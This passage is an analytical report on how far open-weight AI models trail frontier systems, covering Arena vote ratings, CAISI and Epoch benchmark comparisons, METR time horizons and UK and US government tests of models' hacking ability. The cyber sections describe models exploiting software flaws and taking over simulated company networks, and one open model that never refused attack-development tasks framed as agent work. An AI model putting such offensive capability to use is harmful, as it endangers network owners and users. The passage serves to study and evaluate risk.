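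LMArena disputed most of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. It also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them. The critics put the share of open models on the ranking at 8.8%, while LMArena put it at 40.9%, because the critics had left out open-weight models such as Llama and Gemma.

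Arena estimated that a developer gains about 11 points by picking the best score from 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports this. If 50 equally good versions each received 3,000 votes, chance alone would typically put the highest score about 14 points above the true one. This advantage disappears as new votes come in after release. If a developer tested more than ten versions at once, Arena promised to mark the released model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes.

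An 11-point advantage is more than a third of the 28-point gap in the example, and Arena's calculation accounts only for luck. If visitors really like some versions more than others, choosing the winner also selects for whatever they like, and new votes won't undo that. Arena sees this as a benefit because the site helps developers find their best model, which is true if "best" means most popular with its visitors. On easy prompts, though, the most popular version may be the one with the most appealing style.

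Developers do tune models for votes. In April 2025 Meta submitted to Arena an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model. In a statement quoted by Willison, Arena said that Meta had customised this version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made that clearer. Arena changed its rules as a result. According to Willison, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, later said that the released model ranked lower because it had no such tuning. In mid-November 2026 the released version was rated 1,327, below the much smaller Gemma 3 27B at 1,365.

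Another criticism is that Arena's voters may not be typical chatbot users. Chiang and colleagues expected most of them to be hobbyists and researchers who enjoy trying new models. Such people probably ask harder questions than the average user, so the gaps on Arena may be larger than those an ordinary user would notice. Other rankings collect more information about their voters. Scale Labs, for example, takes job titles from the résumés of the people who compare models on its site, but those people aren't a random sample of the public either.

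### What the ratings measure well

Arena's main ranking is headed "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and the votes are a good way to answer that. Visitors write their own prompts, so developers can't train on a fixed list of questions and answers. The ratings also reflect qualities that tests with answer keys mostly leave out, such as tone and clarity. For someone who wants help with letters or travel plans, a small gap in ratings is good evidence that either model will do.

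The ratings can also put models in roughly the right order on harder work. LMArena compared its expert ranking with GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional tasks. Of the five models in both rankings, Claude Opus 4.1 came first, Grok 4 fourth and GPT-4o last in each, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro swapped second and third place. This comparison uses LMArena's result for the thinking version of Claude Opus 4.1. The non-thinking version came below both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the expert ranking, and LMArena didn't know which version was tested on GDPval.

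Ratings are less reliable for measuring how far apart two models are. Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to rejudge a sample of Arena contests. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they spent three to five minutes on each contest, checking facts with a search engine. Their choices matched the original voters' 73% to 83% of the time, only slightly less often than two students agreed with each other (79% to 90%).

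But the students saw a larger gap between the models. In one pair, GPT-4 Turbo, then a frontier system, faced Llama 2 13B, a small open model. GPT-4 Turbo won 81% of the contests according to the original voters, and 87% and 89% according to the two students. That is a lead of about 250 rating points from the voters' judgments and between 330 and 370 from the students'. The prompts and answers were the same, so the difference came from the judging. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of the voters' extra disagreement with the students to mistakes and overlooked factual errors.

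## How large the gap is when it is measured

If easy questions hide the gap, the same two models should get similar scores on easy tests and very different scores on harder ones. CAISI, a US government centre, ran nearly this experiment in April 2026, when it gave a frontier system and a large open model the same nine tests.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5

The open model was DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs a server, and the frontier system was OpenAI's GPT-5.5. CAISI ran DeepSeek on rented hardware with the developer's recommended settings. It also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA Diamond to check the setup.

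The last column of the table shows GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by DeepSeek's. It uses the more precise scores CAISI published in July, where they exist.

| Test | Subject | GPT-5.5 (%) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (%) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 | school competition mathematics | 96 | 96 | 1.0 |
| FrontierScience | olympiad-level science | 79 | 74 | 1.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | fixing faults in real software | 81 | 74 | 1.5 |
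| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 96 | 90 | 2.3 |
| SMT 2025 | school competition mathematics | 99 | 96 | 3.4 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | abstract puzzles | 79 | 46 | 4.4 |
| PortBench | rewriting programs in another language | 78 | 44 | 4.5 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | cybersecurity challenges | 71 | 32 | 5.1 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | school competition mathematics | 100 | 97 | undefined |

CAISI combined the results into one rating per AI system by fitting the one-parameter model to the scores of 35 systems on 16 benchmarks, including older ones that are not in the table. GPT-5.5 was rated 1,260 and DeepSeek 800, each plus or minus 28. This is the 460-point gap used as an example in the earlier sections.

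At first sight, the scores fit the explanation well. The gap is at most three points on the three mathematics tests, where both models score near the ceiling, but it is 34 points on PortBench and 39 on the cybersecurity challenges. Someone who compared the two models only on competition mathematics would call them equal. The mathematics tests no longer rank even the strongest models correctly, since the frontier system Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.0% on SMT 2025 in CAISI's July results, below DeepSeek's 95.7%.

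But a ceiling shrinks only the gap in percentage points. Under the Rasch model, the odds ratio between two models is the same on every item, however easy. If ceilings alone explained the small gaps, and each test contained items of one difficulty, the odds ratio would be about 14 in every row. The measured ratios range from 1 to 5. FrontierScience and SWE-Bench Verified are the hardest to explain by a ceiling, because the gap is small on both even though neither model is near the maximum score.

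Some of the variation is luck. SMT 2025 has only 58 problems, and the published errors allow an odds ratio anywhere from about 1 to about 12. Luck is a poor explanation for the two software tests, though. Their likely ranges are 1.1 to 2.2 for SWE-Bench Verified and 2.7 to 7.7 for PortBench, which don't overlap. (PortBench gives partial credit, so its "odds" are only approximate.)

### Why the odds ratios differ

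One reason is that every real benchmark mixes easy and hard items. Suppose a test has equal numbers of the very easy, midway and hard items from the earlier table for two models 460 points apart. The stronger model scores 63% and the weaker one 40%, an odds ratio of 2.5, although the odds ratio on each item is 14. Mixing can only move the ratio towards 1, which fits the finite ratios in the table all being well below 14.

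A mix of easy and hard tasks could even explain the scores on SWE-Bench Verified. If 73% of its tasks were very easy for both models, 10% were midway and 17% were very hard, two models 460 points apart would score 81% and 74%, exactly as GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek did. Results for individual tasks would show whether this is right. With that mix, one model would solve a task that the other failed about 8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 would be the one that solved it in 93% of those cases. If all the tasks were equally difficult, this would happen 35% of the time, and GPT-5.5 would be the one that solved the task in only 60% of cases. CAISI's table gives only averages, which are the same under both assumptions.

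Another possibility is that DeepSeek was trained for some of the tests. Its developer's report featured tests on which it roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, models that were then two months old. The report left out ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, the three tests with the highest finite odds ratios. PortBench's tasks are secret, and only a few outside parties may have seen those in ARC-AGI-2. But CTF-Archive-Diamond is public, so leaked questions can't explain everything.

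Two other models help separate these explanations. GPT-5.4 mini is a closed model that CAISI rated at 749, close to DeepSeek's rating. GLM-5.2 is a large open model from a different developer that CAISI tested in July. The table shows GPT-5.5's odds of success divided by each model's.

| Test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierScience | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
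| GPQA Diamond | 2.3 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| PortBench | 4.5 | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | 5.1 | 3.7 | 5.1 |

The pattern is much the same in all three columns. Most of the variation therefore seems to come from the tests, either from their mix of difficulties or from how well they separate stronger models from weaker ones, and little of it from anything specific to DeepSeek or to open models. DeepSeek's clearest advantage over GPT-5.4 mini is in mathematics, where it scored three to seven points higher, so its training may have favoured that subject. The comparison can't rule out that every developer, including OpenAI, trains towards the well-known public tests, which would narrow the gaps on those tests.

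This evidence partly supports the main explanation. Ceilings clearly hide most of the gap in mathematics, but they don't explain why two tests of similar average difficulty show such different gaps. A user with moderately hard requests could still see little difference if those requests resemble SWE-Bench Verified more than PortBench.

### Objections to CAISI's choice of tests

The 460-point figure depends heavily on which tests count. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below DeepSeek on FrontierScience and all three mathematics tests, yet its rating is 199 points higher because it did better on the software, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning tests. CAISI gives each of its five domains equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract reasoning test in the published table, so it may carry as much weight as all three mathematics tests combined. A user who cares about mathematics could fairly say the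 rating exaggerates the gap.

CAISI committed to its tests in advance, so it can't have picked them because DeepSeek did badly on them. They may still not represent what people use models for. Outsiders also can't check PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps secret. The secrecy protects against leaks, but CAISI is a US government body comparing a Chinese model with American ones, so independent replication would make its result more convincing.

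CAISI's ARC-AGI-2 scores also differ from the official ones. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put GPT-5.5 at 85% and Opus 4.6 at about 69%, while CAISI put them at 79% and 63%. CAISI averages the results differently. Both models scored about six points lower in CAISI's results, so the comparison between them is probably sound as long as both scores come from the same organisation.

### The gap in months

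Most reports give the gap as a lag, the time since a frontier system first reached an open model's current score. A lag doesn't depend on the units of the scale, but it is unreliable when scores are near the test's maximum. On PUMaC 2024 alone, DeepSeek's lag would be zero, because it tied with a frontier system that came out the same week. From all its tests, CAISI concluded that DeepSeek performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

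Epoch AI's estimate from the same month was half that figure. Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the method. It resembles item response theory, but it treats a whole benchmark as one item and fits it to the models' average scores. Each benchmark gets its own difficulty and a slope, which serves as the discrimination parameter. Epoch AI runs some of the tests itself, takes other scores from public leaderboards, and uses developer-reported scores for some older tests.

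Epoch AI and CAISI agree more closely on the size of the capability gap than on how many months it represents. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points since January and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI likewise rated DeepSeek level with GPT-5 and compared it with GPT-5.5. CAISI's estimate of eight months is the age of the one model that DeepSeek matched, while Epoch's estimate of four months is an average over several months and several open models.

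Other analysts have used the indexes from Artificial Analysis. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) looks up when a closed model first reached each open model's score on the Intelligence Index. Raschka does the same with the Progress Index. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) calculates Kimi K3's lag on both the Intelligence Index and Epoch's index. All the models in the table are large open models.

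| Model | Tests | Source | Date (2026) | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | the developer's choice | cited by CAISI | May | 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's 16 benchmarks | CAISI | May | 8 |
| Best open models, January to May | Epoch Capabilities Index | Edwards and Emberson | May | 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Intelligence Index | yaroslavvb | June | 3.4 |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's benchmarks | CAISI | July | 6 |
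| Kimi K3 | Intelligence Index | scaling01 | July | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3 | Epoch Capabilities Index | scaling01 | July | 4.4–5.3 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Progress Index | Raschka | December | 3.1 |

Three of these models appear twice, and for each, the choice of tests changes the lag by about three to six months, which is as large as most of the lags. A headline such as "open models are four months behind" therefore means little unless it specifies the tests.

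scaling01 blames the makeup of the Intelligence Index. Tasks for agents and fairly short programming problems made up 58% of its weight in July, and its fixed weights take no account of how difficult each test is or how well it separates models. That makes it a better measure of everyday usefulness than of general ability, in this view. Developers' own selections can be more flattering still. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published for Kimi K3, the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19. The selection included no tests of long documents and little serious mathematics.

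### Public and private tests

The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the test questions. An informal analysis of 17 benchmarks in 2026 found open models four to six months behind closed ones on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. It set score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and counted the months between the first closed model and the first open model to pass each threshold. The result fits the difference between DeepSeek's own tests and CAISI's.

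The natural explanation is that developers of open models train more on public tests, either deliberately or by failing to remove leaked questions. But some of the difference may be due to the subject tested, since all three reasoning benchmarks in the analysis were private. People who run private tests also often have outside companies host open models so that the developers do not see the questions, and a badly configured host can lower a model's score. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on some private tests, since OpenAI had access to part of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. CAISI ran the models itself and still found a long lag, so hosting is unlikely to be the main cause.

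The lag is similar on specialised tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists about seven months for reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, measured in September 2026, and six to seven months for cybersecurity, measured in October. Few developers are likely to have tuned a model for furniture assembly, so training for the test probably had little effect on that result.

### How the definition changes the answer

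The lag also depends on when it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December Raschka put it at 93 days, because 29 days had passed without a better open model. The lag is shortest on release day, so an average over several months, such as Epoch's, will usually be longer.

A model can be only a few months behind and still score below the current frontier. yaroslavvb found that GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind, with a score of 51, the same as GPT-5.4, but the best closed model had already reached 60. In July, scaling01 forecast that Chinese developers would match Claude Mythos Preview between 6.6 and 12.5 months after its release, which is longer than Kimi K3's lag of about five months at the time.

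Past trends in the lag have predicted its later size poorly. In mid-2026, Doubleword's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (2026) extended a line of best fit until the gap reached zero on that date. Doubleword warned that the line came from a single benchmark and repeated the analysis with 18 benchmarks. On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days, though on a different index.

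All these figures leave out models that the leading companies have built but not released, so Edwards and Emberson think the true gap is probably larger than their estimate. This makes no difference to a user choosing between available models, but it matters to anyone who wants to know how long the world has to prepare before an ability becomes freely downloadable.

Tests can miss differences that experienced users notice. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) compares models on four tests of agents' work. GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release, which agrees with CAISI's finding that the two are similar. Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5, yet staff at SemiAnalysis, the research firm that produced the paper, still preferred Fable for daily work. The paper attributes this preference partly to the software around Fable and largely to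 the tests, which represent real work imperfectly and which developers can train for when the tests are public. This fits the main explanation, because these heavy users give their models hard tasks, but it shows that an impression isn't always less informative than a score.

### Models that fit on one card

There is less evidence on small open models, but it suggests a larger gap. On the Progress Index, the best small open model scored 300 points in early December 2026, more than twice as far behind the leader as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

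Raschka's dates also give a minimum lag for the small models. Amazon's large open model Ergo scored 323, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before 3 December. Frontier systems must have passed 300 by then, so the best single-card models were at least 177 days behind, and possibly much further, compared with 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The lag appears longer for an earlier model on Epoch AI's index. Alibaba's hosted version of Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, from February 2026, scores 144.9. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, scores 147.3, so the small model was at least ten months behind on these estimates. It was about 12 points below Gemini 3.1 Pro, a frontier system from the same month. The margin of error for the Qwen model runs from 141 to 151, which is wide enough to change the lag by many months. In August 2025, Epoch estimated a lag of 6 to 12 months for models that run on a single graphics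 card, and nothing here suggests that it has since fallen well below that range.

Small models still score near the bottom of the scale on the hardest current tests. Inkling 2 Mini, one of the best of them, scored 20 out of 100 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index in November 2026.

A home user's copy may be weaker than these figures imply. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives Progress Index scores for Qwen3.8 27B at several settings:

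| Setting of Qwen3.8 27B | Progress Index |
|---|---|
| Longest reasoning | 303 |
| Medium reasoning | 290 |
| Short reasoning | 283 |
| No reasoning | 262 |

Turning off reasoning lowers the score by 41 points, more than the 31-point gap between Kimi K3.1 Pro and the frontier. People often turn it off on home computers because long reasoning is slow. These scores come from a version of the page without the newest small models. Nanbeige4.3-33B has 306 points in that version, compared with 299 in early December, so differences of a few points between small models mean little.

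On the same list, Gemma 4 31B scores 254 points, 114 below Claude Fable 5.2 and 49 below Qwen3.8 27B at its best setting. Yet Arena's voters would choose Gemma's answer over the top-rated model's about 40% of the time. A model can be among the weaker ones of its size on hard tests and still seem almost as good as the leader in conversation.

A small model's lag also varies by ability more than a single index suggests. In April 2026, Qwen3.5 27B drew level on the Intelligence Index with GPT-5, a frontier system then eight months old. Artificial Analysis found that the small model led on agentic tasks, 55 to 46, but trailed on the factual test, −42 to −10. Even a much larger Qwen3.5 model, with 397 billion parameters, scored −30 on that test.

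### The eight-hour claim

Task length is another measure of difficulty. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the research organisation METR gives AI agents more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each task takes a skilled person. It then fits a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve used in item response theory, with task length in place of difficulty. An agent's *50% time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

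Mozilla used this data to claim that leading open and closed models differ only on tasks of eight to twelve hours. Its calculation starts from a lag of 4.4 months. Closed models' horizons double every 5.5 months, so 4.4 months corresponds to tasks 1.74 times as long. The closed model Claude Opus 4.6 has a horizon of about 12 hours, and dividing by 1.74 gives the open model a horizon of about 7 hours.

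A horizon isn't a limit below which a model always succeeds, however. An open model with a 7-hour horizon fails more than half of all eight-hour tasks. How quickly success falls depends on the slope of the curve. Kimi K2 Thinking, a large open model from November 2025, had a 50% horizon of 58 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, so its odds of success roughly halved whenever the task length doubled. If both of Mozilla's models follow the same pattern, their success rates are:

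| Task length | Closed model succeeds (%) | Open model succeeds (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 98 | 97 | 1 |
| 1 hour | 92 | 87 | 5 |
| 4 hours | 75 | 63 | 12 |
| 8 hours | 60 | 46 | 14 |
| 12 hours | 50 | 36 | 14 |
| 24 hours | 33 | 22 | 11 |
| 48 hours | 20 | 13 | 7 |

Mozilla is right that the gap is widest on tasks that take eight to twelve hours, but it narrows much more gradually outside that range than Mozilla claims. It is almost as large on four-hour and 24-hour tasks. The gap never exceeds 14 points, so even someone who delegates only day-long tasks would need dozens of them to be confident which model is better. There is almost no difference on tasks of 15 minutes or less, which probably include most chat requests.

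The 14-point maximum is far below the 58 points that CAISI's ratings imply for a midway item. The two figures come from different models, tests and measures of difficulty. Task length is only a rough guide to difficulty, because tasks of the same length include both easy and hard ones. METR reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Averaging over such a mixture flattens the curve and shrinks the apparent gap, as it does within a benchmark.

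This also limits what repeated attempts can achieve. louismegatron, a forum user who analysed older METR data, argued that Chinese open models could match leading American ones by running each task twice, and would still be cheaper. If every task had an independent 50% chance of success, two attempts would raise the success rate to 75%. But if a third of tasks always succeed, a third always fail and the rest succeed half the time, two attempts raise it from 50% to only 58%. The person running the model must also be able to tell which attempt worked.

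Mozilla's window is based on little recent data about open models. METR found in 2025 that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed like frontier systems from late 2024, and its list of updates includes no open model after Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025. A longer lag would bring the window's lower edge down considerably. With CAISI's lag of eight months instead of 4.4 months, the open model's horizon would be 4.4 hours. With a lag of ten months, the minimum that Epoch's scores suggest for Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, the horizon of a model that runs on a single card would be about 3.4 hours.

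The best closed models have also improved since Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. At Mozilla's rate of doubling, those available in December would have a time horizon of around 40 hours. METR can't confirm that with its present tasks, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

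## Judging the risk from freely downloadable models

A small open model and a frontier system can probably both write a convincing scam e-mail, so the casual impression that they are equal is about right for that kind of misuse. Governments worry more about harms that take long, difficult work. To take over a company's network, for example, an attacker has to find a weakness, write code that exploits it, and move from machine to machine. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that one simulated attack of this kind would take a human expert about 20 hours. Ordinary chat almost never includes a task of that length, so it can't show whether a model could finish one.

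Casual checks of a model's safety can mislead in a similar way. GLM-5.2, a large open model, refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests that CAISI sent it. But it never refused when CAISI had it work as an agent on ten tasks that involved developing an attack, with no malicious purpose stated. Someone who tried a few malicious-sounding questions in a chat window would wrongly conclude that the model won't help with hacking.

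### Small differences over many steps

As in the earlier example of a 50-step job, small differences in reliability at each step become large differences in the chance of finishing a long task. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved about 99% and 96% of the problems on SMT 2025, which looks almost equal. If a task has n independent steps that must all succeed, and a model has a chance p of succeeding at each one, its chance of finishing the task is pⁿ. Over 32 steps, a model that gets 99% of steps right finishes 72% of the time, and one that gets 96% right finishes 27%.

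| Success per step | Finishes 8 steps | Finishes 32 steps | Finishes 32 steps with one retry per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 72% | 99.7% |
| 96% | 72% | 27% | 95% |
| 90% | 43% | 3% | 72% |

In real runs, the steps may not be independent. Suppose the 96% model gets every step right in half its runs and has a 92% chance of getting each step right in the other half. It still averages 96% per step, but it finishes 53% of its runs instead of 27%.

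Retries weaken the result even more. With one retry per step, the gap between the 99% and 96% models shrinks from 45 points to 5. However, this assumes that the model detects each failure and that its second attempt is as likely to work as its first. A retry won't help if the model lacks the skill a step requires. In a real network, a failed attempt may also alert the defenders.

### Kimi K3's votes and test results

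The Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, a large open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described awe among developers and alarm in Washington.

In Arena's blind votes on front-end programming, which covers the parts of a website that visitors see, voters preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model. *Kimi K3实测* (老编聊科技, 2026) gives its rating there as 1,679, compared with 1,631 for Claude Fable 5 and 1,618 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 48-point lead over Claude Fable 5 means winning about 57% of votes between the two. In Arena's general text ranking, Kimi K3 tied with GPT-5.6 Sol and placed above the standard version of Claude Opus 4.8.

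A week after the launch, the British and American institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One part of the assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. A model gets partial credit for each stage it reaches in turning a flaw into an attack. The final stage is code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. In the other part, a model had to take over a simulated company network of about 20 machines in 32 steps. Each model had ten attempts.

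| Measure | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Arena rating, front-end programming | 1,679 | 1,631 |
| ExploitBench, average score | 32% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, code execution | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Simulated network, completed | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 |

Kimi K3 earned almost half as many points as the leaders but never achieved code execution, the stage that matters most. Partial credit therefore makes it look closer to them than it is at that stage. It made only 41 attempts, so its true success rate at code execution could still be a few per cent.

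The network results fit the chain calculation fairly well. If every step were equally hard, a model that succeeded on 95.8% of steps would reach step 17 on average, and one that succeeded on 99.3% would reach step 28.5. A difference of 3.5 percentage points per step, which few people would notice in conversation, is enough to explain the difference in how far the models got. At those rates, Kimi K3 would complete the network 25% of the time and the leaders 80%, but the measured rates were only 10% and 60–70%. The later steps may be harder, but with so few attempts the shortfall could also be luck.

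The size of the gap also depends on which closed models are compared. In CAISI's earlier tests, GPT-5.5 scored 41% on ExploitBench and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Those scores aren't exactly comparable with the joint test, where GLM-5.2 scored three points higher than it had earlier. Still, Kimi K3 was probably much closer to GPT-5.5, which was then about three months old, than to the newest leading models.

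### Why Kimi K3 did worse at hacking

Difficulty alone may not explain why Kimi K3 did so well in votes and so badly at hacking, because it did well on some other long, hard tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) tested the model on office work that involved thousands of files and required finished spreadsheets and presentations. It took nearly an hour per task and met 51% of the marking criteria, compared with 56% for Claude Fable 5 and 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Someone who used it for demanding office work could fairly have called it a frontier system.

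The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests why Kimi K3 was weak at hacking in the joint test. An American official had accused Moonshot of training the model on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so such outputs would teach a model general knowledge and programming but little about attacks. This is a hypothesis, and the joint test provides little evidence for or against it because it doesn't show what Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on.

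AISI and CAISI measured the full ability of the American models by disabling an outer layer of safeguards that the public versions have. Kimi K3's own safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks. The test therefore compares the models' abilities, and an ordinary criminal would get less help from the American models than you would expect from the table.

### The lag in hacking ability

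Earlier that month, AISI had published a broader study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared two large open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with older closed ones. It put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The lag was shorter on narrow tasks, which each test a specific skill. AISI used 70 of them, ranging from problems for people with little security experience to ones for specialists with ten years of it. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every difficulty level as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. CAISI also found that the two models had similar hacking ability. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and hadn't been at the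 frontier in hacking even when it came out. DeepSeek's lag on that test was therefore longer than the headline range.

The chain calculation explains why a given difference in ability produces a larger difference in success on long tasks, but not why the lag was longer on the network. If GLM-5.2 had matched Opus 4.6 on every step, it would also have matched it over all 32. Either long attacks require something that the narrow tasks don't measure, such as keeping to a plan for hours, or the result is partly chance. AISI treats the comparison on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than narrow tasks. AISI also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks a hacking skill or because it loses track of a long task.

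AISI also notes that it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so they may be slightly stronger than they appeared. It adds that the results cover only hacking and can't be used to predict whether open models will repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

In October, Lee and Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (2026) estimated the lag from Epoch AI's index of hacking ability. The best open model on the index was GLM-5.3, another large model. The estimate agrees with the upper end of AISI's range, but the two may not be fully independent, because AISI's narrow tasks and simulated networks were among the roughly fifteen benchmarks in the index when Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) introduced it in June. Both estimates are longer than the three months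 that Raschka measured for general ability in December, though that figure is for the newer Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### Why some security tests showed no gap

In June 2026, some security tests suggested that there was no gap. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found that GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating security incidents and finding software flaws. Two weeks later, GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, about half of GPT-5.5's score.

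Both results may be right, because finding a flaw and building a working attack are different skills. Epoch AI concluded that AI systems were already very good at finding flaws before Mythos Preview. It mentioned a claim by the startup AISLE that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview's clear advantage was in exploiting flaws. Scores on tests of finding flaws may therefore be near the maximum, as they are on the school mathematics tests.

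Epoch AI found the same ceiling effect in a comparison between two closed models. Many of the tests that people first used to compare GPT-5.5 with Mythos Preview were close to their maximum scores, so the two seemed about equal. Harder tests such as ExploitBench then showed a large gap. (Some of the confusion had another cause, since some testers had used an earlier and weaker version of Mythos Preview.)

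### Behind the frontier but still dangerous

People who rely on casual impressions confuse how far an open model trails the frontier with whether it can do something dangerous. These are different questions, because the Rasch formula for the open model's chance of completing a task doesn't include the frontier system's ability.

In the earlier examples, where two models are 460 points apart, the stronger model succeeds on the moderate task 95% of the time and the weaker one 57%. If that task is dangerous, the weaker model is still dangerous despite being far behind. On the hard task, the stronger model succeeds 10% of the time and the weaker one only 0.8%. If both improve by 460 points, the weaker model will reach 10% on the hard task and become much more dangerous, even though the gap between them will be the same.

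Real models' results on the simulated network show this. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported that no AI model had completed it before Mythos Preview, which did so in three of ten attempts in April 2026. GPT-5.5 completed it twice, and Kimi K3 completed it once in July. The leading closed models had improved by then and were well ahead, but Kimi K3 had completed a task that no AI system could at the start of the year.

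A single success matters because an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 10% chance, at least one of ten will succeed 65% of the time. After one success in ten, though, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone has given it a way in. They also noted that the simulation has no active defenders, doesn't penalise actions that would set off alarms, and contains a deliberately planted route to the goal. Against a defended network, ten attempts that set off alarms could be much less useful than the 65% figure suggests.

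By December, open models had become considerably more capable. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new simulated networks with better defences. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on one network, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. Neither completed the hardest network, which had no planted route, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra models completed it in every run they finished. AISI judged that open models had improved since July but that their lag had stayed about the same.

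Moonshot cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The model still matched Mythos 5 and refused none of AISI's tasks. AISI didn't test whether the model could build attacks from known flaws, which was Kimi K3's weakest area, so that weakness may remain.

A model can also do damage with an easier task than taking over a network. In *AI can turn security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) studied the period after a security fix is published but before it reaches users' computers, when anyone can study the fix to learn what was wrong. GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for a popular web browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, although Epoch estimated that it was six to seven months behind the frontier.

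A developer can test an open model against a fixed level of danger before releasing it. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* did this for gpt-oss, its family of open-weight models. Researchers trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a malicious user might. This worst-case version still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below the level that OpenAI classes as "High" for biological risk. The comparison with o3 helps to judge the danger only because OpenAI had already measured o3 against that fixed level.

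### Tests of models that fit on one card

All the official results above are for large open models. Few published tests cover small open models on dangerous tasks, so the risk from small models is much less certain.

In *Pentest Tests*, an informal exception, raesene (2026) gave 22 models six exercises, each with 15 minutes to break into a deliberately misconfigured cluster of servers. Qwen3.6-35B, which fits on one graphics card, succeeded in four of the six, as did the much larger GLM-5.2. Gemma 4 31B, which also fits on one card, succeeded in one. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in all six.

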